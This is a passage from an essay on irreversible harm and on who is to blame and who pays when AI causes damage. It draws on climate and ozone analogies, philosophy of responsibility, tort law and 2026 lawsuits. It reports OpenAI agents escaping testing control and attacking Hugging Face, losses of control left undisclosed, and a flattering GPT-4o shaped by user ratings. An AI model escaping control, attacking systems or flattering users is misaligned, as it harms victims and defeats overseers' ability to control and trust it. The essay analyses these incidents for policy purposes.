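|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Decades | Stopping the release of chlorine and bromine |
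| Warming from CO2 | Centuries to many thousands of years | Removing CO2 from the air |
| Sea-level rise | Thousands of years | Cooling the planet until ice sheets regrow |
| Extinction of a species | Permanent | No known method |
| Release of a dangerous model's weights | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Finding and deleting every copy |
| Loss of control over AI systems | As long as the systems can keep control | Defeating systems that may resist |
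| Human extinction | Permanent | Nobody would be left to try |

Between 15% and 40% of the CO2 that people emit will stay in the air for more than a thousand years, according to the UN climate panel. Sea level responds even more slowly, because deep water takes centuries to warm and ice sheets take longer to melt. The panel expects the sea to rise 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and 19 to 22 metres with 5 °C of warming.

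People could in principle reverse the warming, but in practice it is very nearly permanent. Lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2. At $200 a tonne, well below what it now costs to capture CO2 from the air with machines, this would cost about $44 trillion, or more than a third of the world's annual economic output.

Nobody can yet reverse an extinction. The animals that the company Colossal Biosciences presented as revived dire wolves in 2025 were grey wolves with 20 changes to their DNA. After the worst mass extinctions, the variety of life has taken millions of years to recover.

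Releasing a model's weights is permanent in a different way. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. LLaMA did little harm, and an old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. A leak of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be much worse. Preventing 99% of CO2 emissions also prevents nearly all the further warming, but if developers prevent 99 out of 100 releases of equally dangerous models, the one that gets out may do almost as much harm as all of them.

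Loss of control can be temporary, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tallinn fears AI that no longer needs people to run it, and he compares switching it off to ending COVID-19, which still circulates despite governments' efforts to stop it. But people eradicated smallpox, which also spread without their help, and the last natural case was in 1977. Unlike the smallpox virus, however, a capable AI system might notice the campaign against it.

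Garfinkel doubts that people have ever controlled their future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, slavery and new diseases would follow. He suggests a more precise fear, which is that even the most powerful people would have unusually little influence over their own lives. Earlier generations had little control over history, but they could still repair a dam, overthrow a king or move away from a failing harvest.

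### When nobody can make repairs

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as lived three thousand years ago. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach eight billion again in about 460 years. Killing the remaining 80 million would add only about 1% to the death toll, but it would rule out any recovery. Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion because they hold that people who never come to exist lose nothing. On that view, killing the last 1% matters mainly because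 of the people who die.

Both sides of that dispute can agree that repairing damage requires survivors with working laboratories, factories and governments. People dealt with ozone loss by discovering the damage, banning its cause and waiting. Once the people and institutions needed to do this are gone, a better treaty or a faster response is useless, so prevention is the only remedy. If the test is whether known remedies still work, damage that destroys the ability to repair it is different in kind, even if it grew gradually up to that point.

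Nature and some other human activities could also destroy people's ability to repair the damage. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to make repairs, and Kemp and colleagues worry that extreme warming could destroy the institutions needed to limit it. People can also lose only part of this ability, as when a drought bankrupts a poor country's government that would have built reservoirs.

AI could still make recovery harder in a way that asteroids and warming could not. After an asteroid impact, survivors in a mine or on a remote island could start again once the dust settled, because the asteroid would do no further harm. An AI system that treated people as an obstacle might search for the survivors, or take the land and power stations they needed to rebuild.

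## Who can be blamed for harm that nobody intended

Most of the harms people fear from AI would leave survivors, who would want to know whom to blame. People usually blame someone only if that person helped to cause the harm, had some control over it, and knew or should have known that it might happen. Someone who meets all three conditions may still not be blamed if they had a good enough reason to act.

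Deserving blame is different from owing compensation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues distinguish five meanings of responsibility: taking one's duties seriously, having a duty to bring something about, having to explain oneself, deserving blame, and having to pay. The parents of a small child who breaks a neighbour's window may have to pay for it without deserving any blame.

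### One driver among billions

Climate change has so many contributors that it is hard to say any one of them caused it. Philosophers call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for such a harm the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, and van de Poel and colleagues used climate change as their example in a 2012 paper. In van de Poel's definition, the problem occurs when a group is morally responsible for something but none of its members is.

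*Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change* (Piazza, 2021) applies three of van de Poel's conditions for responsibility to climate change. Whoever is responsible must be capable of moral choice, be able to affect the outcome, and do wrong by bringing it about. Piazza thinks a single person meets only the first condition, because nobody can prevent climate change by cutting their own emissions. Humanity as a whole meets all three, provided people can coordinate well enough to act together.

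The argument depends heavily on that proviso, since humanity has no meeting to make decisions. Van de Poel and colleagues also consider groups that have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organize against a harm. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* gives the example of people who could free a man trapped under a collapsed building by lifting the beams together. Governments have had a climate treaty since 1992 and meet about it almost every year, so it is reasonable to expect them to organize against climate change.

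E-International Relations rejects the conclusion that nobody is responsible for climate change, partly because it leads to inaction. But that doesn't make the conclusion false. A better reply would show that individual emitters do act wrongly.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, argues that no defensible moral principle gives individuals an obligation to reduce their emissions. His example is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday for fun. The planet would still warm without that drive, and the drive would do no harm if nobody else emitted anything. He allows that it would be morally better not to waste the fuel, and that people who save it deserve praise. He also thinks governments have an obligation to act.

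Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend this view against later objections. They compare the drive to plucking one hair from someone's head, which never makes that person bald. According to Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, burning a gallon of fuel adds about as much to the CO2 in the air as a single drop adds to a flood one metre deep that covers over 40 times the area of Vatican City.

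One reply is that if all emissions together do great harm, the average emission must do some. The philosopher John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause one or two people to suffer seriously or die. The harm may come in steps, so most drives make no difference and a few make a large one. Suppose one drive in a million sets off a flood that kills someone. A person who goes for a drive for fun, without knowing which drive will do this, takes a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death.

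Mark Budolfson, whom Vance quotes, objects that if one driver stayed at home, someone else's emissions would cross the same threshold at almost the same moment. The world's fossil fuel use and industry release as much CO2 as burning the drive's gallon of fuel does, about 9 kilograms, in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. But Budolfson treats the drive as only making the harm happen sooner. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, and when people stop emitting, the total emitted will be 9 kilograms lower if the driver stayed at home. At the UN climate panel's estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of CO2, the drive warms the planet by about four millionths of a billionth of a degree. Nobody could feel that, but it affects billions of people for a very long time. So the drive more plausibly does a tiny amount of harm than none.

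### When someone else would do it anyway

Vance has a reply that works even if the drive makes no difference. It starts from Sinnott-Armstrong's case of four people pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside. Three would be strong enough, so a passer-by who joins in doesn't change what happens, but plainly does wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because the passer-by intends the harm, unlike a Sunday driver.

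Vance changes the case so that everyone is pushing only for light exercise. They all know that the person inside will die, but none of them intends it. Joining in still seems wrong. Vance concludes that people generally do wrong by joining a harmful group activity if the harm is severe, they intend or foresee it, and they could stay out without giving up much. This principle rules out the Sunday drive but not a drive to the only job someone can get.

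Sinnott-Armstrong's counterexample is a crowded airport where so many people are talking that passengers miss announcements and flights. Someone adds to the noise by saying loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this person does nothing wrong. Vance replies that it depends on what is at stake. Suppose staff have handed out leaflets warning that the noise could do serious harm, and a courier carrying a kidney misses a gate change, so the patient dies. Vance thinks that even the complaint would then be wrong. The verdict is less obvious than for the car, perhaps because the speaker is one of hundreds and the patient is far away, although both are also true of the Sunday driver.

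How much someone is to blame may also depend on what the other contributors know. Suppose a reliable source wrongly tells a large group of boat owners that a paint solvent is harmless, and they pour enough of it into a lake to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that it is toxic, also pours in a little. *Being implicated*, which presents this case, argues that people can fairly resent Adam's recklessness but not hold the death of the fish against him, because the others were innocent. If this is right, someone who understood global warming in 1965 was less to blame for the result than an equally careless person is now, when most other large emitters also understand it.

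AI developers often say that if they did not build a dangerous system, a rival would. This is a poor excuse, as it would be for someone who joins a group already pushing a car towards a cliff edge. A company could add that dropping out would cost it a great deal, but lost profit does little to justify taking part in something that kills people. A better defence is that the company makes the outcome safer by taking part, like someone who joins the group to steer the car away from the edge. To use that defence, the company needs evidence that it is having this effect.

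An employer who replaces a few staff with AI is more like the Sunday driver, since any effect on humanity's collective power comes from millions of such decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* describes an even larger group. If a model learns a bias from the English language, some responsibility may belong to everyone who has spoken English, including the dead. It is hard to see how they could be blamed, because hardly any of them could have known about the bias or done anything about it.

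### Machines that nobody fully controls

The company that builds an AI system plainly helps to cause what the system does, but it is less clear whether the company has enough control over the system to be blamed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule for machines, which is that the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator can learn from the instructions what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

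A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this rule, because its behavior changes after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He calls such cases a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly should answer for the harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame. He expects the gap to widen because people will not give up such useful machines.

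Today's language models fit this description less well than the lift does. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so they can test the same version that customers will use. They still can't predict everything it will do, but blame rarely requires anyone to predict a particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whom the car will hit, and a power company doesn't know which heatwave its emissions will make worse. Matthias replies that statistics cannot settle who is responsible, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. But a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts fail, and how badly, can decide whether to sell them, even if it can't control what a particular lift does.

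Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are common or important. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find or reduce its dangers, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. So is anyone who knowingly takes a high risk or means to do harm. A gap can therefore occur only when everyone involved took proper care, and Königs says nobody has explained when the machine's independence would excuse people in such cases. He also sees little reason to worry about these gaps, because people would still be blamed for carelessness and so would still have a reason to be careful.

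Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to accept that a responsibility gap exists but not consider it a problem. Königs had partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that if a gap is a problem by definition, then his claim is that there are no gaps, so the two disagree largely about what “gap” means.

A harder problem for Königs is defining proper care. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge can bear, but AI developers have no agreed way to show that an agent is safe. A developer could test as much as its rivals and still test far too little, and following common practice is not always an excuse. In 1932 an American court found the owners of two tugs at fault for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The court could say what the owners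 should have bought, but nobody can yet say with much confidence what an AI developer should do. A careful developer might therefore cause a disaster without clearly deserving blame, though it would still have to justify releasing a system that it did not know how to check.

Others accept that there is a problem but deny that AI created it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap is either the problem of many hands or the older problem of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Both problems apply to any large company. In a 2024 paper, the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant point to evidence from cognitive science that people often lack both control over their behaviour and insight into its causes. They argue that because people hold one another responsible anyway, a lack of knowledge and control can't be what makes AI special.

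Vallor and Vierkant do see the "vulnerability gap" as new. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes it as a critical imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. Blame changes people's behaviour partly because they can feel ashamed, lose friends or lose their jobs, none of which applies to an AI system. This makes an AI system different from an oil company, whose staff can suffer all three. But the people who make the AI system are as open to blame as oil executives are.

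*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, one about knowledge and one about control. The distinction is useful for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Better records might have let OpenAI discover the attack sooner, but stopping its agents from messaging one another would have required a separate remedy.

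*Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could close the gap just by declaring that they take responsibility for what a machine does. A chief executive who did this would owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology. But if she had been careful, her declaration wouldn't change that, so she would not deserve the blame that a reckless person does.

### Whether an AI agent's choice lets its maker off

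In law, a person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier act and the harm. In England, Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to another man, who injected himself and died. A court convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords overturned the conviction in 2007 because the man had freely chosen to inject himself.

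People are sometimes held responsible for harm that someone else freely chose to cause. In a 1948 case, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator responsible for the loss, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door.

An AI agent also makes choices that come between its developer's decision and the harm. But *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most people who have considered the matter think machines cannot be moral agents, so a human being must always answer for what people do with their output. If that is right, an AI agent's choice isn't the kind that breaks the chain of responsibility, just as the rosy wolfsnail's choice of prey did not excuse the officials who released it on Moorea.

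If AI agents one day become capable of moral responsibility, their choices might break the chain of causation, but then people could blame the agents. There would be a gap in responsibility only if an agent's choice excused its developer even though nobody could hold the agent responsible, and it is hard to think of a reason for such a rule. Even a fully responsible agent might not excuse its developer, because preventing harmful choices is part of the developer's job, as locking the door was part of the decorator's.

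Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. When he asked for the discount, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay.

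Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of someone who deliberately puts an enemy, a recovering alcoholic, in a situation where it is hard not to drink. The schemer is responsible for some of the resulting harm, but that doesn't make the drinker any less responsible. The paper reports, however, that people often treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so finding one culprit makes the others seem less guilty. A company could therefore make itself look less responsible by calling its AI agents autonomous, even if its own conduct hadn't changed.

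An oil company has a better claim to this excuse than an AI developer does, because billions of free adults choose to burn the fuel that causes the warming. The excuse is still fairly weak, since many of those customers had no other way to get to work, and petrol has little use except as fuel, so the company knew what would happen. When a criminal uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers, a free human act also comes between the developer and the harm. How much that excuses the developer depends, as with the decorator, on whether it should have expected the crime.

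### What emitters and AI developers knew

In *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, Kingston names two main objections to holding past emitters responsible for climate change: they did not know what their emissions would do, and many of them no longer exist. Ignorance completely excuses a mill owner in 1800, but it does not excuse a government or an oil company since 1990. It is also a weaker excuse for someone who could easily have found out. Vance thinks everyone has at least a minimal duty to learn about the effects of what they take part in, so people who refuse to believe in climate change can't use their disbelief as a defence.

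Exxon knew more about global warming than almost anyone. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found that between 63% and 83% of the warming forecasts its scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 proved accurate. But in March 2000 the company, by then ExxonMobil, ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. If it did, it wronged the public, however much CO2 it caused, by making it harder for customers and voters to know what they were contributing to. It would then also deserve some of the blame for what they did in ignorance.

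DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It announced in March 1988 that it would stop, days after a scientific panel confirmed that the layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica. The company kept its word, but for thirteen years it judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 similarly promised not to develop or release a system if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

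AI developers have been much more open about the danger than Exxon was. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and both Anthropic and OpenAI went on to build more powerful systems.

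These warnings affect blame in two ways. They give governments and the public a chance to respond, which Exxon's advertisement did not. They also weaken any later plea of ignorance, because a developer that has said it can't predict what its systems will do can't use that as an excuse when one of them does harm.

Warning the public about a risk is not the same as getting their permission to impose it. The warning on a packet of cigarettes lets a smoker decide whether to take the risk, but a baby in the same room has no choice. Most of the people a powerful AI system could harm also have no way to decline the risk.

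AI developers know less than Exxon did about what will happen, and estimates of the danger differ enormously. A developer who releases a system while sincerely believing the danger is very low is less reckless than one who releases the same system believing the danger is high. That gives developers a reason to prefer low estimates, so blame also depends on whether they reached their estimate honestly.

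### Side effects that need a justification

Someone who foresees a harm can still say they did not intend it. The doctrine of double effect sets out when that is a good defence. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may use force in self-defence even if the attacker dies, provided the aim is to survive and the force is no greater than necessary. A modern example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die. The doctrine can permit this, but it does not permit bombing the same people to frighten their government.

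In its traditional form the doctrine has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them.

| Condition | Heating a house with coal in 1950 | Pushing the car for exercise | Releasing a risky AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not wrong in itself | Met | Met, if the act is just pushing a car | Usually met |
| The person does not aim at the harm | Met | Met | Met |
| The harm is not the means to the benefit | Met | Met | Disputable if the system learns from harmful mistakes |
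| The benefit is important enough to justify the harm | Probably met, since people needed the heat | Not met | Depends on the risk, the benefit and the alternatives |

The people pushing the car fail only on the last condition, because exercise is not nearly important enough to justify a death. The rules of war that Königs discusses similarly require a commander to keep foreseen but unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means that will work. Not intending the harm is therefore only part of a defence. Many philosophers reject the doctrine because they think only the results matter, but they too would require the benefit to outweigh the harm.

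The condition about means could be a problem for some AI systems, but not for coal. Smoke does not help to heat a house, whereas Matthias points out that a machine that learns by trial and error needs to make errors, so the executive's long wait on the 34th floor is part of how the lift improves. If the error injured someone, the injury might be a means to a better machine. Developers can mostly avoid this by letting systems make their mistakes in simulations, but they do not always do so. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, came partly from a reward based on the ratings of real users.

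For most AI systems, the difficult condition is the one about the size of the benefit. Suppose a system would save a million lives a year through better medicine but has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. That risk amounts to eight million expected deaths, which by a simple count the benefit would outweigh after eight years. But suppose another year of testing would halve the risk. Waiting would then prevent four million expected deaths, while a million people would die whom the system could have saved. Releasing the system at once would be unjustified, even though it might be better than never releasing it. The same reasoning applies to burning coal today. A power company has to compare coal with other ways of generating the electricity, not with having no electricity.

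If a rival would release an equally dangerous system during that year, waiting would save far fewer people, or none. On Vance's view, the company would still do wrong by going first, as the extra person does by pushing the car. Someone who judges only by results might say the company should go ahead. Two companies could each defend an early release by pointing to the other, although everyone would be safer if both waited.

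## Who must prevent the harm and who must pay

Blaming a company for releasing a dangerous AI system doesn't compensate the people it harmed or stop its rivals from doing the same. Governments have developed taxes, lawsuits and treaties to limit pollution and compensate the people it harms. Some of these would work for AI with little change, but others depend on features of pollution that harm from AI doesn't share.

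### Making the polluter pay

According to the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should pay for preventing it and for the damage it does. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an early version in 1972, and governments endorsed a broader one at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992.

The principle is a remedy for externalities. Take the mill owner who earns £10 from a bale of cloth while its smoke costs his neighbours £15. If he has to pay for the damage, he will stop making cloth unless he can make it more cleanly. If a £4 filter removes four-fifths of the smoke from each bale, he pays £3 for the remaining damage and still earns £3. The government doesn't need to know about the filter, because the charge gives the owner a reason to look for one.

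Carbon taxes and tradable permits apply the principle to CO2. By the World Bank's 2025 count, they covered about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They work because every tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming. Governments could charge data centres for their carbon in the same way, but the other harms of AI have no similar unit. A tax on each request to a model would be the same for a recipe as for help with attacking a hospital's computers. For most of these harms, those responsible can be made to pay only after something has gone wrong and a court can measure the damage.

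The closest legal equivalent of the polluter-pays principle is strict liability, which requires whoever causes harm to pay for it, even if they were not at fault. It became part of English law after John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts or been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords held that he had to pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. Courts in many countries now apply similar rules to explosives and wild animals. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes treating the most advanced AI systems the same way.

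Under negligence, the more usual rule, victims must show that the company failed to take proper care, which is hard to define for an AI developer. Strict liability avoids that problem and also gives a careful company a reason to consider whether to release a system at all. Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 million but do $80 million of damage to strangers, even with every sensible precaution. A developer that took those precautions would owe nothing under negligence and would release the system, but under strict liability it would lose $30 million by doing so and would hold the system back.

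The weakness of strict liability is that a developer pays for harm to strangers but can't charge for all the good it does them. If the same system also gave strangers free medical knowledge worth $60 million, releasing it would benefit people overall, but strict liability would still prevent the release. Governments can partly correct this by subsidizing useful research.

### Charging for a disaster in advance

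No company could compensate for the deaths of a million people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate. The first problem is older than AI. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but TEPCO could not cover the costs of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which the government now puts at more than 20 trillion yen, and the state took control of the company in 2012. Noema's article explains that bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company that would already be ruined by killing a million people has no further financial reason to avoid killing two million.

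Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who works mainly on climate law, proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, he wants courts to "pull forward" the payment by adding punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

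Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $100 million. It also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident of the same sort, with $5 million in damage. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens, the developer pays an extra $100 million on average. This gives the developer a financial reason to prevent the disaster, even though it would never have to pay for the disaster itself.

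Punitive damages must be much larger for a riskier system. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, they have to be $100 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil therefore combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance, and the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't release its system, so insurers would in effect have the power to approve new models, although they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

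Courts would have the same difficulty, because the award depends directly on the chance of catastrophe, and the median superforecaster and the median AI expert differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the loss. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and the Court might have to change its position.

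A company might also hide the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A developer would then pay far more for an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company than for a delivery robot that damages a fence. In an essay published by LawAI, he also admits that liability works badly for disasters that come without warning. He concedes too that if one company's progress pushes the leading companies to hurry and take less care, courts couldn't reasonably make that one company pay for the resulting harm.

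These limits are partly why people disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they choose to be certified by a government-approved private body. This gives developers a reason to accept inspection, but could leave a victim of misuse without anyone who can pay.

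Weil's proposal is strongest where small failures have the same cause as large ones, as seems to be true when AI agents evade controls. It does little about gradual disempowerment, which may involve no accident and no single company to sue.

### What states owe one another

A catastrophe would also cross borders, and one government can't simply fine another. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. UNRIC's *Climate* reports that the judges agreed unanimously that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith. The court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of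 States* (2025). States also have an older, unwritten duty to prevent significant harm to other countries, which each state owes to all the others, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*.

The duty is to take care, so a state doesn't break it merely because warming continues. But a state can break it by failing to control private companies, and the court mentioned fossil-fuel subsidies and exploration licences as possible breaches. Every country contributes to climate change, but the court said scientists can work out each one's share, so each can be responsible for its own conduct. Countries that suffer damage may be entitled to reparations, as Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere reported in *ICJ* (2025).

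Much of this reasoning could apply to AI. The duty not to harm neighbours goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, though a private company ran the smelter. A government that knowingly lets a company on its territory test AI agents that attack computers abroad is in a fairly similar position to Canada's. However, no international court has decided such a case, and the 2025 opinion is about the environment.

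Enforcement would be even harder, because the opinion is not binding and neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI companies are based, accepts the court's general authority to hear cases against it. A court would also have no common unit for measuring each country's share of the risk.

### Payment in Europe, disclosure in America

Within countries, courts and regulators have more power. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It confirms that software is a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the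 person shows it is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.

This helps people harmed by AI, since few of them could explain why a model with billions of weights did what it did. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so judges still have to decide how safe an AI system should be. Makers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company that sold CFCs in the 1930s could have used this defence. An AI developer might try it, but it would be hard to use for a type of failure that researchers had already described. If the developer still controls the model and can update it, knowledge gained after the release counts too.

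Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Jason Lemkin could not have claimed for his company's deleted database, but someone could if an agent erased their family photographs. The directive doesn't cover a lost job or a gradual loss of political influence. Governments may set up a fund, preferably without public money, to compensate people when a maker goes bankrupt, but they don't have to.

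American states have mostly required AI companies to disclose risks rather than pay for harm. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) compares the three laws, which all apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to have a yearly outside audit.

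The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out harm that accumulates from many small incidents. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the heaviest duties, and victims cannot sue under the Illinois law. The laws could still help victims indirectly, because a court can compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan.

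CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones, close to what companies already did, became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and created new liability for them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even the milder laws may not last, because a bipartisan proposal in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law of its own by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

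### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He relied on two much older parts of state law, which prohibit unfair business practices and public nuisances. A public nuisance is an interference with something a whole community has a right to, such as clean water or a clear road. Bonta alleges that the way OpenAI tests its models is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who uses a computer on the internet.

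In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had got out. His argument that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments applies the polluter-pays principle to AI.

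OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman answered that California's suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a weak defence if common practice is itself careless. In 1932, a court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, even though tugs did not commonly carry them. But the spokesman's point could be a good argument for an industry-wide rule.

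Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would total only $3.5 million, so the orders would matter more.

Californian courts have accepted a similar argument about a product. In 2017 an appeal court found that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. Climate cases have been less successful. In 2011 the US Supreme Court stopped several states from using federal nuisance law against power companies, because Congress had given a federal agency the job of controlling emissions. A federal AI law might block suits like California's in the same way, depending on its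 wording.

Other plaintiffs are testing strict liability. Florida included a strict liability claim in its June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If these suits succeed, they will be evidence that old remedies can deal with at least the smaller harms of AI. California's case is easier than many future ones would be, because it involves one developer, one victim that noticed, and repairable damage.

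### Acting before the harm is clear

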